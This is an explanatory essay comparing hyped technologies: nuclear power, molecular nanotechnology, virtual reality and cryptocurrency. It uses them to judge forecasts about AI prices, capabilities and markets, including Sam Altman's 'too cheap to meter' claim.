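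Nuclear power repaid some investors but not others. For years, American regulators let utilities recover construction costs through customers' bills, so shareholders could profit from a plant even if it was a bad deal for the public. But investors who had lent to a group of public utilities in Washington State lost heavily when it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, after abandoning two unfinished reactors.

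The score for effect on society is the most debatable. Nuclear power probably fails the test for a transformative technology, because it changed how some countries make electricity much more than it changed how most people live or work. Reactors generated 68% of France's electricity in 2025, which is large-scale use, but a kettle there works the same way whether its electricity comes from uranium or coal. Someone who scored nuclear technology as a whole, including the bomb, would reach a different answer.

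Nuclear power is therefore an example of a technology that fell short of famous promises but still proved useful. A sceptic in 1954 would have been right to reject Strauss's prediction about price, but the next forty years would have proved them wrong if they had also concluded that reactors would never supply much electricity.

### "Intelligence too cheap to meter"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has applied Strauss's phrase to AI several times, at first only as a hope. *Too cheap to meter?* (Stark, 2024) quotes him as saying that "we should all hope for" a world where intelligence is too cheap to meter. In a June 2025 blog post, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he called this "well within grasp". The next month he told an audience at the Federal Reserve that it looked as though "we're about to deliver" it, according to *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next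 frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

He was less consistent at an infrastructure summit in March 2026, where he said that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like electricity or water, but also that it was important to make intelligence too cheap to meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he called "too cheap to meter" an old energy-industry phrase that "didn't quite work".

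Altman's evidence is the falling price of AI. In a February 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), he said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. His example was that the price per token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's price list doesn't support this. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at launch and GPT-4o cost $5 in May 2024, so the input price fell sixfold. The figure of 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and less capable model, which at 15 cents per million input tokens was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output.

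The general claim is better supported than the example. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Such figures may exaggerate the trend, since developers can tune a cheap model to do well on a familiar test. Prices can also understate costs when suppliers sell at a loss, as the early reactor manufacturers did. Still, there is an important difference from nuclear power. Altman made his prediction after customers had already seen large price cuts, whereas Strauss made his three years before the first American central nuclear power station reached full power, and costs then rose.

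Yet total spending on AI has risen as these prices have fallen. OpenAI's revenue grew from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025. Spending can rise when use grows faster than prices fall. If the price of a token falls tenfold and customers use thirty times as many tokens, they spend three times as much. Customers also move to newer and more expensive models, many of which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

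Unmetered water works because a household can only use so much. Demand for AI has no obvious limit, since one company could run thousands of copies of a model day and night. While chips and electricity are scarce, suppliers need to ration them, and metering does this. AI at a fixed level of capability could therefore become almost free while the best AI remains expensive and metered.

Cleveland Electric Illuminating's objection that fuel was a small part of the electricity bill also applies to AI, because intelligence is only part of the cost of many things people want from it. A model might suggest a promising drug for a few cents, but a company would still have to make the drug, test it on patients and wait for the results.

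## What happened to molecular nanotechnology?

Molecular nanotechnology depends on an "assembler", a machine that builds objects by putting molecules exactly where a program specifies, and nobody has made one. The field therefore never got as far as nuclear power, whose engineers built working reactors but failed to build them cheaply. The word "nanotechnology" has also come to mean other research, on which governments have spent billions of dollars. By one count, the market for nanotechnology in this second sense passed $1 trillion in 2013.

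### What Drexler proposed

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk at Caltech called "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He suggested that factories could build smaller factories, which would build even smaller ones, until people could arrange individual atoms. Few people took much notice until the 1980s.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the idea into a plan. In a 1981 paper, he pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machinery. A ribosome, for example, makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order encoded by a strand of RNA. Drexler thought engineers could design new proteins, build simple molecular machines from them, and use those to build better machines from tougher materials. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined where this would lead. *Drexler and Smalley make the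 case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) summarises his vision of assemblers that would build anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and let them colonise the solar system.

Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid and wait for them to collide. In Drexler's factory, conveyors would carry molecules to tiny mechanical arms, and each arm would press a reactive molecule against one chosen spot until a bond formed. He calls this mechanosynthesis. The arms could work very fast because they would be so small. If an arm one metre long can swing once a second, an arm a millionth as long can swing a million times a second with its tip moving at the same speed.

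A single assembler that placed a million atoms a second would be too slow to be useful. Twelve grams of diamond contain about 6 × 10²³ carbon atoms, so the assembler would need about 19 billion years to build that much. Finishing in an hour would take 170 trillion assemblers working at once. Nobody could build that many by hand, but if each assembler could copy itself, one would grow to 170 trillion in about 48 doublings.

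### Grey goo

The same arithmetic made people afraid of the technology. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 68 billion, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though he noted that they would run out of raw materials long before that. He warned that tough, escaped replicators might consume living things, a scenario known as "grey goo".

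In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took up the warning in a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread without limit. He proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of predatory nanobots, brought the fear to a much larger audience.

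Drexler thought the danger was a reason to do the research sooner, before a hostile country did. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory wouldn't need free-roaming replicators. Its machines could be fixed in place and depend on supplies that don't exist in nature, so someone would have to build grey goo on purpose. Regulators have instead had to deal with more ordinary hazards. Drexler and Pamlin (2013) note in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* that some inhaled nanoparticles can pass into the bloodstream and that some are toxic.

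Both the hopes and the fears about molecular nanotechnology assumed that someone could build an assembler. One prominent chemist tried to reassure the public by arguing that assemblers were impossible.

### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley of Rice University shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He said that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. By 2001 he was a leading advocate of public funding for the field and had founded a company to make carbon nanotubes. In his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and wrote that "the simple answer is never".

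Smalley gave two reasons for thinking a molecular assembler couldn't work. He called the first the "fat fingers" problem. The way an atom bonds depends on the positions of all the atoms around it, so he thought an assembler would have to control every one of them, with a separate arm for each. But the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and the arms wouldn't all fit because they are made of atoms too. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom would bond to the arm holding it, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right place.

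Drexler and several colleagues replied that most of those arms were unnecessary. Many reactions involve only two molecules, one of which can sit on a surface while a single tool holds the other. The neighbouring atoms are already bonded to one another and mostly stay where they are. Some atoms will stick to some tools, but engineers could choose reactions in which they don't. Their best evidence was the ribosome, which couldn't build proteins if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental problems.

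Experiments gave some support to the case for molecular nanotechnology. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee at Cornell University used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom on a silver surface, then applied a voltage to bond the two. In 2003 a group in Osaka removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, using only the mechanical force of a microscope tip. The tip did release the atoms, so Smalley's second objection, that atoms would stick to the manipulator, can't hold in every case. But both groups worked at low temperatures and moved one atom or molecule at a time, which is very far from making 12 grams of material.

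The two men argued directly in a set of letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, since the assemblers he proposed, like enzymes and ribosomes, didn't need such fingers. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He concluded that an assembler that used enzymes could make little beyond the materials of biology, while one that didn't would need chemistry that nobody had discovered.

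Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together and keep other molecules away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

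Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. His argument that such machines could make only a limited list of products was stronger. Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can assemble one family of molecules to order, but they don't show that dry mechanical arms can do the same with diamond or metal. In 2003 Drexler had calculations to support that idea but almost no experiments. Smalley never showed that the list had to be short. Neither man had the laboratory results needed to settle the question.

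*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council review that Congress had requested, reached much the same position. Congress had asked only about molecular self-assembly, in which molecules fall into place by themselves, but the review committee also considered Drexler's proposals. It found that his arguments drew on accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build. It likened this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to present-day studies of space elevators. The first satellite was launched 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, while nobody has built a space elevator.

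The committee was particularly concerned about errors. If a machine misplaces one part in a million, a product with a billion parts will contain about a thousand faults. A molecular factory would therefore need an extremely low error rate or a way to find and fix mistakes. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict such a factory's error rates, speed or energy efficiency, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

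### How the word changed meaning

When Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, he meant building with molecular machines. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000, defined it by size instead, as research and engineering at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, whether or not anyone controls where each atom goes. Under that definition, stain-resistant coatings and computer chips with small enough features both count as nanotechnology.

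The initiative coordinates the research of many federal agencies and doesn't hand out grants itself. Total funding had passed $12 billion by about 2010, according to the research-assessment group WTEC. Most of it supported work on materials, chemistry, electronics and medicine, and scientists in those fields could win grants without any interest in assemblers.

Drexler's supporters think politicians funded nanotechnology to get molecular manufacturing and got something else. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that lawmakers had molecular manufacturing in mind when they discussed nanotechnology, while the industry's own aims were modest. Drexler and Pamlin likewise attribute the decision to fund the National Nanotechnology Initiative to the promise of atomically precise fabrication. President Clinton's speech announcing the initiative, at Caltech in January 2000, only partly supports this account.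 He quoted Feynman on arranging atoms one by one, but his examples of the benefits were light materials stronger than steel, a memory device the size of a sugar cube, and the detection of tumours only a few cells across, none of which requires an assembler.

Researchers who wanted funding had reasons to distance themselves from Drexler. Smalley feared that talk of runaway nanobots would turn the public against the whole field. In his last letter, he described visiting schools near Houston and reading thirty pupils' essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those pupils were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. By then Drexler had started to call his goal "molecular manufacturing", which he later changed to "atomically precise manufacturing".

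### The trillion-dollar market

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published a forecast that products in which nanotechnology played a key role would be worth more than $1 trillion a year by 2015. Companies and researchers quoted it in business plans and grant applications for years. Funk writes that the forecast helped justify more than $20 billion of government support. A report by the consultancy Cientifica misstated the forecast's figure of about 2 million workers as 200 million.

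Analysts arrived at such large sums by counting the full price of anything that contained some nanotechnology. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* takes an example from Cientifica's report. If a drug costs $100 a dose and contains ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, the whole $100 is counted, which makes the market look 1,000 times bigger. Nanowerk points out that the market for colour pigments, measured this way, would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars instead of two or three billion, because it would include every product that contains pigment.

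Lux Research, another consultancy, predicted in 2004 that sales of products containing nanotechnology would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. Assembly's *Nanotechnology Poised to Affect Manufacturing Worldwide* reports that Lux expected sales of basic nanomaterials to total about $13 billion in 2014, or 0.5% of the $2.6 trillion. The National Research Council's committee could not verify the basis for Lux's estimates.

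By a later count, the NSF's forecast came true two years early. Bergeson & Campbell's *NSF Announces Availability of Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology* (2014) describes a Lux study that put revenue from "nano-enabled" products above $1 trillion in 2013. Lab Manager gives the study's 2010 figure as $339 billion, so revenue had roughly tripled in three years. However, the NSF and the initiative's coordinating office funded the study, and nanotechnology may not play a key role in a product that contains it. Lux's own forecast of $2.6 trillion for 2014 did worse, since revenue would have had to more than double in a year to reach it.

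The market for nanomaterials themselves stayed small. Funk wrote in 2019 that the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most heavily promoted nanomaterials, was far below $5 billion and barely growing.

None of these market figures included assemblers, but one official forecast came closer to Drexler's idea. Mihail Roco, the NSF official who led the planning of the initiative, expected four generations of products. The fourth, due around 2015, would be systems in which each molecule had its own structure and job. By then, chemists had made some molecular machines in the laboratory, but nobody was selling products of that kind. Three of the chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work.

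The two meanings of nanotechnology make it hard to classify in a list of hyped technologies. In Drexler's sense it counts as a failure, because nobody has built what he promised. In the official sense every modern smartphone is full of nanotechnology, because its chips have features far smaller than 100 nanometres, and one could argue that the field has changed how most people live. But chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades before the initiative began, and would probably have continued even if nobody had used the word.

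### Refuted, unfunded or late?

As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a desktop molecular factory. Scientists can build with atomic precision in a few special cases. Biochemists design proteins that don't exist in nature, which was the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Other scientists fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes. In Australia, Michelle Simmons and her colleagues place phosphorus atoms at selected sites in silicon to make experimental quantum processors. These methods either make only one kind of material or work extremely slowly, whereas Drexler's factory would have to make many materials quickly.

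Nobody has refuted the idea of molecular nanotechnology. Smalley showed at most that one design for an assembler wouldn't work, and Drexler said he had never proposed that design.

Lack of money is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. Drexler complained in 2003 that uncoordinated science projects would never produce a molecular factory, which he said needed a single engineering programme. No government has paid for such a programme on a large scale, but there has been at least one serious small test. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million over five years to try out proposals for building diamond by mechanosynthesis. His group managed to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by mechanical force, but didn't build diamond. This suggests that the first steps are harder than they look in a computer model, though one modest grant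 can't settle whether a large programme would succeed. The lack of funding is itself weak evidence that the technology is difficult, because investors might have come forward if early experiments had led to something they could sell.

Molecular nanotechnology may just be late. *Engines of Creation* set no firm deadline, so under the 20-year rule for undated promises it counts as having failed in 2006, but believers can always ask for more time. In his preface to the 2013 report, Pamlin wrote that the hype about nanotechnology was over and delivery had begun, and compared it to the internet, which many people had dismissed shortly before it took off. Gerard criticised blockchain's promoters for using the hype cycle in the same way. Pamlin expected the transformation within a generation, "maybe even just a few decades", so it is too early to score his forecast.

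### How far the comparison with AI goes

In 1995 or 2005, anyone assessing molecular manufacturing had almost nothing to measure. No one had built even a crude assembler, so no one could track improvements in how many atoms it placed per hour, how often it made mistakes or how many different reactions it could perform. Drexler's readers had to judge a design on paper. AI developers, by contrast, have sold working systems to millions of people, and researchers can give each new model the same tests as the last one. The failure of molecular nanotechnology is therefore poor evidence against claims about what AI can already do or how quickly it has been improving.

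The history of molecular nanotechnology is better evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet than about current ones. People who expect AI to surpass humans at everything often point out that the human brain is a physical object, so general intelligence must be physically possible. Drexler similarly pointed to ribosomes to argue that molecular assemblers were possible. In both cases, the natural example shows that physics allows something of the kind, but not that engineers can build it, or something far better, within any particular time. Unlike Drexler, AI forecasters can extrapolate from existing systems, but having an early product to study doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. In 1970, utilities could study operating reactors and still badly underestimated the cost of the next ones.

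The trillion-dollar forecasts are more directly relevant to AI, because analysts can use the same accounting for any technology that companies add to existing products. If a software firm adds a chatbot to a $100-a-month bookkeeping package and pays an AI company $2 a month to run it, an analyst could report either $2 or $100 of monthly AI revenue.

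## Why has virtual reality been announced so many times?

Unlike molecular nanotechnology, virtual reality (VR) has had working products for almost forty years. A VR headset puts a screen in front of each eye and redraws the picture as the wearer's head moves, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. Companies have promoted headsets as the next great medium in four waves since the late 1980s, with a boom in online worlds on ordinary screens in between. None led to widespread adoption of VR headsets.

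### From VPL to the Vision Pro

VPL Research, a Californian company founded by Jaron Lanier, sold a headset in the late 1980s for about $9,400 and a glove for about $9,000. With the computers needed to run them, a full system cost more than $100,000. From 1991 the British company Virtuality let the public try VR in arcades for a few dollars a game. Nintendo released the Virtual Boy for home use in 1995 at $180, but it sat on a table stand, showed only red images on black and didn't track the player's head. Nintendo had forecast sales of 3 million by March 1996. It sold about 770,000 and dropped the product within a year. VPL had already collapsed, and Virtuality became insolvent in 1997.

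Second Life, an online world that opened in 2003, needed no headset, but it revived the hope that people would spend much of their lives in virtual places. Companies built shops there, and Reuters opened a news bureau in 2006. In 2007 Gartner predicted that 80% of active internet users would have a "second life" in some virtual world by the end of 2011. Second Life peaked at about a million regular users, when roughly 2 billion people were online. It still operates as a small business with loyal customers.

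The next headset wave began in 2012, when Palmer Luckey's company Oculus raised $2.4 million on Kickstarter. By then, smartphone makers had driven down the price of small, sharp screens and motion sensors. Facebook agreed to buy Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014, before Oculus had sold a consumer product. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, predicted that the technology would become part of daily life for billions of people. The Oculus Rift went on sale in 2016 for $599, and buyers also needed a powerful PC.

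In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta, after the "metaverse", a network of shared virtual spaces where people would work, play and shop. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped it would reach a billion people within a decade. In February 2024 Apple released the $3,499 Vision Pro, which it presented as the start of "spatial computing", a successor to the Mac and the iPhone. The research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 in the first year. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, conceded in October 2024 that it was not a mass-market product.

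Companies keep returning to virtual reality partly because other industries supply them with better parts. They also want to own whatever replaces the smartphone. Facebook reached most of its users through phones that ran Apple's or Google's software, and it estimated that a single change to Apple's privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. Owning the next platform could be worth so much that a company can reasonably invest in VR even if it thinks success is unlikely. The number of launches therefore overstates how often well-informed people thought success was likely.

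### Forecasts for 2025, 2026 and 2030

Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016) predicted that virtual reality and augmented reality, which overlays images on the user's view of the real world, would be an $80 billion market by 2025. That was about the size of the desktop PC market at the time of the report. Hardware would account for $45 billion and software for $35 billion, with manufacturers shipping 125 million headsets a year. The report also included a fast scenario of $182 billion and a slow one of $23 billion. Hamilton (2016) explained in *Nearly 6 Million Wired VR Headsets Could Ship in 2016, Analyst Says* that in the fast scenario, headsets would grow from a niche device into a general computing platform.

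The market fell short of even the slow scenario. IDC expected manufacturers to ship roughly 14 million devices in 2025, about a ninth of Goldman's figure, and its count included smart glasses with no display. Meta, the leading headset maker, took in $2.2 billion from VR, AR and smart glasses that year. Even if that were only a quarter of the world's spending, the total would have been about $9 billion.

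Goldman's analysts had tried to be careful. They assumed that people would adopt headsets much more slowly than they had smartphones or tablets, and that headset prices would fall much as the prices of earlier devices had. They were right about prices. Between the Rift in 2016 and Meta's Quest 2 in 2020, the price of an entry-level headset fell from $599 to $299, and the Quest 2, unlike the Rift, didn't need a PC. That was a fall of about 14% a year, slightly faster than for tablets, whose price had fallen fastest of the five products Goldman compared. But Goldman had compared headsets only with televisions, computers, tablets and phones, which had already sold in huge numbers, so the comparison could help predict how quickly prices would fall once headsets were popular, but not whether they would become popular.

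A more modest forecast did better. Deloitte predicted that VR would have its first billion-dollar year in 2016 and that committed gamers would do most of the spending. The research firm SuperData later put the year's revenue at about $1.8 billion.

Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people, or about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. Gartner defined the metaverse as a persistent, shared virtual space that people could enter from any device, so phone and computer users count. Roblox, a popular platform of user-made games and perhaps the closest thing to a metaverse, had about 150 million daily users in autumn 2025. Even if all of them had stayed for an hour, they would have been about 7% of the number Gartner predicted. Gartner had also greatly overestimated virtual worlds 15 years earlier, in its forecast about second lives.

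Nobody can yet score the largest forecasts, which are for 2030. McKinsey (2022) estimated that the metaverse could be worth up to $5 trillion by then, and Citi's *Metaverse and Money* (2022) put the potential market at $8 trillion to $13 trillion, with about five billion users. Citi's total depends on what it called a "broad definition", which includes phones, PCs and game consoles. About five billion people already used the internet at the time, so a generous scorer could count Citi's user forecast as correct even if nobody bought a headset.

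E-commerce made up $2.6 trillion, more than half, of McKinsey's total. This raises the same doubt about counting the full price of every product as the nanotechnology forecasts did.

McKinsey surveyed more than 3,400 consumers and executives, and 59% of the consumers said they preferred at least one metaverse activity to its physical equivalent. Survey answers like these are a poor guide to behaviour. Four months later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Meta's original target was 500,000 by the end of the year.

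### What Meta spent

Meta reports its VR and AR business, including smart glasses, as a division called Reality Labs. The table gives the division's revenue and operating loss in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 2.2 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 19.2 |

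The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta (2026), and the losses for 2019 to 2021 come from Meta's earlier published results. The loss for 2022 is from Fortune (2023), the figures for 2023 are from Coinlive, and the revenue up to 2021 is from UploadVR.

Revenue at Meta's Reality Labs division stopped growing in 2021, while losses nearly doubled over the next four years. In 2025 the division spent almost $10 for every dollar it took in. In 2026 it lost $4.0 billion in the first quarter (Meta, 2026), $4.6 billion in the second (TechSpot, *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026*, 2026), and $4.1 billion in the third (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026). Its losses since the start of 2019 total about $101 billion. TechSpot's total of about $88 billion covers only late 2020 to June 2026. Both totals cover years of work on AR and smart glasses as well as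 VR.

Meta doesn't publish headset sales, but in early 2023 *The Verge* reported an internal figure of nearly 20 million Quest headsets sold since 2019. That would be respectable for a games console, but it is tiny compared with smartphones, of which manufacturers ship more than a billion each year.

Meta began to retreat from VR in January 2026. It cut about 10% of Reality Labs' staff, up to 1,000 people, and said it would retire Workrooms, its app for VR meetings, according to Storyboard18's *Reality Labs bleeds $19.1 billion in 2025*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, admitted that VR hadn't grown as fast as executives had hoped, according to Thubron's *Meta Reality Labs posts worst quarter ever*. In October the company reported that Quest sales had fallen again, and Zuckerberg said it would release new VR devices only when it had "major breakthroughs".

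Meta's retreat from VR is gradual. Meta (2026) expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026, only slightly less than in 2025, and about $15 billion in 2027, as it moves investment mainly to AI. IT之家's *Meta 调整 VR 硬件优先级*, a Chinese news report, quotes Zuckerberg as still believing that VR is the starting point for everyday holographic glasses, but putting "superintelligence" first.

Zuckerberg justifies Meta's spending on AI with much the same argument that could have justified its spending on VR. Thubron, in *Zuckerberg's metaverse dream is collapsing after billions in losses*, quotes him as saying that it would be "very unfortunate" to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that the greater risk was in spending too little. Meta plans capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, which is more than Reality Labs has lost in almost eight years. The size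 of that sum is not a reliable sign that AI will succeed, because Zuckerberg had the same control over the company when he spent heavily on the metaverse.

### The obstacles that went and those that stayed

Engineers have largely solved the problems that made 1990s headsets crude. Virtuality's first machines showed each eye about 100,000 pixels, while Meta's Quest 3 (2023) shows each eye about 4.6 million. Early headsets also took so long to measure a head movement and redraw the picture that the scene seemed to swim. Modern headsets use cameras and sensors to track the wearer around a room, and the delay is usually too short to notice. An arcade machine cost tens of thousands of dollars, whereas the Quest 3S went on sale in 2024 for $299, though Meta has since raised the price.

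Motion sickness has proved harder to cure, because delay was only one of its causes. When a player pushes a joystick to walk through a virtual corridor, the eyes detect movement that the inner ear doesn't. In *The virtual reality head-mounted display Oculus Rift induces motion sickness and is sexist in its effects*, Munafo, Diedrick and Stoffregen (2017) had 36 people explore a virtual haunted house this way for up to 15 minutes. Twenty felt sick, including 14 of the 18 women. Designers can avoid the conflict by having players jump from place to place or stand still, but this limits what they can build.

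Headsets are also still heavy. The Quest 3 weighs about 515 grams and the Vision Pro over 600, with most of the weight on the front of the face. They cut the wearer off from everyone else in the room. A shared virtual world is dull unless friends own headsets too. Studios won't make expensive games for a small audience, and the audience won't grow without games. Zuckerberg once suggested that about 10 million users would be enough for the business to sustain itself. Meta probably sold its ten-millionth Quest in 2021, but it kept subsidising developers. IT之家 reports that Meta cut much of its funding for large VR games in 2026.

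The most serious obstacle may be that a headset is no better than a screen for most tasks. In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, Biener and colleagues (2022) had 16 people do their normal jobs for a week in VR and a week at a desk with a comparable set-up. In VR they reported 42% more frustration and 48% more eye strain, and felt 16% less productive. Two others gave up on the first day. The researchers deliberately used a cheap headset, so a better one might have narrowed the gap, but people would have had no reason to switch unless it was better than the desk.

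VR does have clear advantages where the task depends on feeling present. Freeman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 100 people with a fear of heights to either automated VR therapy or their usual care. Fear fell by about two-thirds on average in the VR group and hardly changed in the other. A virtual ledge, unlike a picture of one on a monitor, is usually frightening enough to practise on. Some games and training for dangerous jobs benefit for the same reason, but few people need VR for these purposes every day.

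### Two readings of repeated failure

Sceptics argue that each failed wave makes the next less likely to succeed, because it is evidence that most people don't want to wear a headset. Optimists reply that each wave removes obstacles, so the next has a better chance. People have the same disagreement about AI's history of booms and busts.

Some made-up numbers show how the two readings differ. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 gives equal weight to the hypothesis that every wave of VR will fail and the hypothesis that each wave has a 20% chance of success. The first wave then has a 10% chance of success. After four failures, the probability of the second hypothesis has dropped from 50% to 29%, because four failures had a 41% probability under that hypothesis and were certain under the first. The fifth wave's chance of success is 20% of 29%, or about 6%.

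In another version of the second hypothesis, engineers remove obstacles and the chance of success rises from 2% in the first wave to 5%, 10%, 20% and finally 40% in the fifth. Four failures still lower the probability of this hypothesis from 50% to 40%. But the fifth wave's overall chance of success is now 40% of 40%, or 16%, compared with 1% for the first. Failures can therefore make a forecaster less confident that progress will ever be enough but more hopeful about the next attempt, provided that engineers are removing the obstacles that stopped the earlier ones.

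The count of four failures may also be too high. The Oculus and metaverse waves involved the same company and the same line of headsets, and Apple's launch overlapped with both. If a single problem, such as the weight of the headsets, caused all three to fail, they are closer to one failure than to three.

Virtual reality may have kept arriving before the hardware was ready, or most people may not want it even when it works well, and there are precedents for both. AT&T launched its Picturephone in 1964 and few people wanted it, but video calls became routine once phones had cameras and fast connections. Television makers launched 3D sets around 2010, decades after the first 3D films and with much better pictures, but had largely stopped making them by 2017.

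How people respond to better headsets would be more useful evidence than either precedent. If price and picture quality were the main obstacles, revenue should have grown as both improved. It was no higher in 2025 than in 2021, though partly because lockdowns had inflated sales in 2021. If price was what had held buyers back, they should also keep using their headsets once they have paid. But in 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use within six months. Both facts favour the sceptics, though weight or comfort could still be the real obstacle.

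Meta's next headset will partly test that possibility. KultureGeek's *Meta Quest : face au recul des ventes* describes a pair of VR glasses that weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as the Quest 3, and are due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99. They are lighter partly because the computer is in a separate unit connected by a cable. If owners still wear them for hours a day after a year, weight was probably a large part of the problem. If owners stop using them, as many Quest owners did, the sceptics' reading becomes much stronger. Poor sales alone would be weak evidence, because Meta will have reduced the weight but raised the price, which could also deter buyers.

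## How does the cryptocurrency boom compare with the generative AI boom?

Unlike virtual reality, cryptocurrency has found plenty of buyers, but most of them hope to sell it for more than they paid rather than use it. Sceptics often compare it with generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or sound) because the two booms overlapped and attracted some of the same people. Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on which promises about cryptocurrency they have in mind, since some have come true much more fully than others.

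Cryptocurrencies run on blockchains. Futurism's *Burst Bubble* explains that a blockchain is a shared list of transactions, copied across many computers so that no central body such as a bank controls it. The computers gather new transactions into a block and add a short code calculated from the previous block. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match and the other computers reject the altered copy.

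Promoters have made three main promises about cryptocurrency and the blockchain technology behind it. Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, presented it in 2008 as electronic cash. By about 2015, banks and consultancies were promoting the blockchain itself as a better database for business, with or without a currency. Many investors care about neither use and see bitcoin as an asset to hold, like gold.

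### Everyday money

The most serious test of cryptocurrency as everyday money took place in El Salvador. In September 2021 the country made bitcoin legal tender and offered $30 of it to every citizen who downloaded a government app. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households and found that most people who had downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the $30. In January 2025, under a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund, the country stopped requiring businesses to accept bitcoin. Few people in richer countries use cryptocurrency as money either. In a Federal Reserve survey, 7% of American adults had held or used it in 2023, but only about 1% had bought anything with it.

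Bitcoin has clearly failed as everyday money, partly because its network handles about seven payments a second, while Visa's handles thousands. Its unstable price is a bigger problem. A shopkeeper who accepted $1,000 of bitcoin at its peak in October 2025 and kept it would have had about $410 in early December 2026. Rising prices also discourage spending, because people who expect bitcoin to go up would rather keep it. In 2010 a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and even after the recent fall those coins would be worth over $500 million.

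### A database for every business

Some predictions about blockchain's use in business came with dates. In March 2015, the World Economic Forum asked technology executives and experts when they expected 21 changes to happen, including 10% of world GDP being "stored on blockchain technology". *Deep Shift* (2015), the Forum's report on the 816 responses, found that 57.9% of respondents expected this by 2025. The average expected date was 2027, excluding respondents who answered "never".

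The forecast is hard to score because GDP measures a year's production, while a blockchain records ownership. A generous test would compare the value of everything on blockchains with annual GDP, which is about $120 trillion, making the 10% target $12 trillion. All cryptocurrencies together were worth $1.95 trillion in early December 2026, so they would have to grow sixfold by the end of 2027 to reach it. The conventional assets that firms have put on blockchains, such as government bonds and private loans, are worth only about $39 billion, or 0.03% of GDP, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *How macro forces rewrote crypto's playbook in 2026* (2026).

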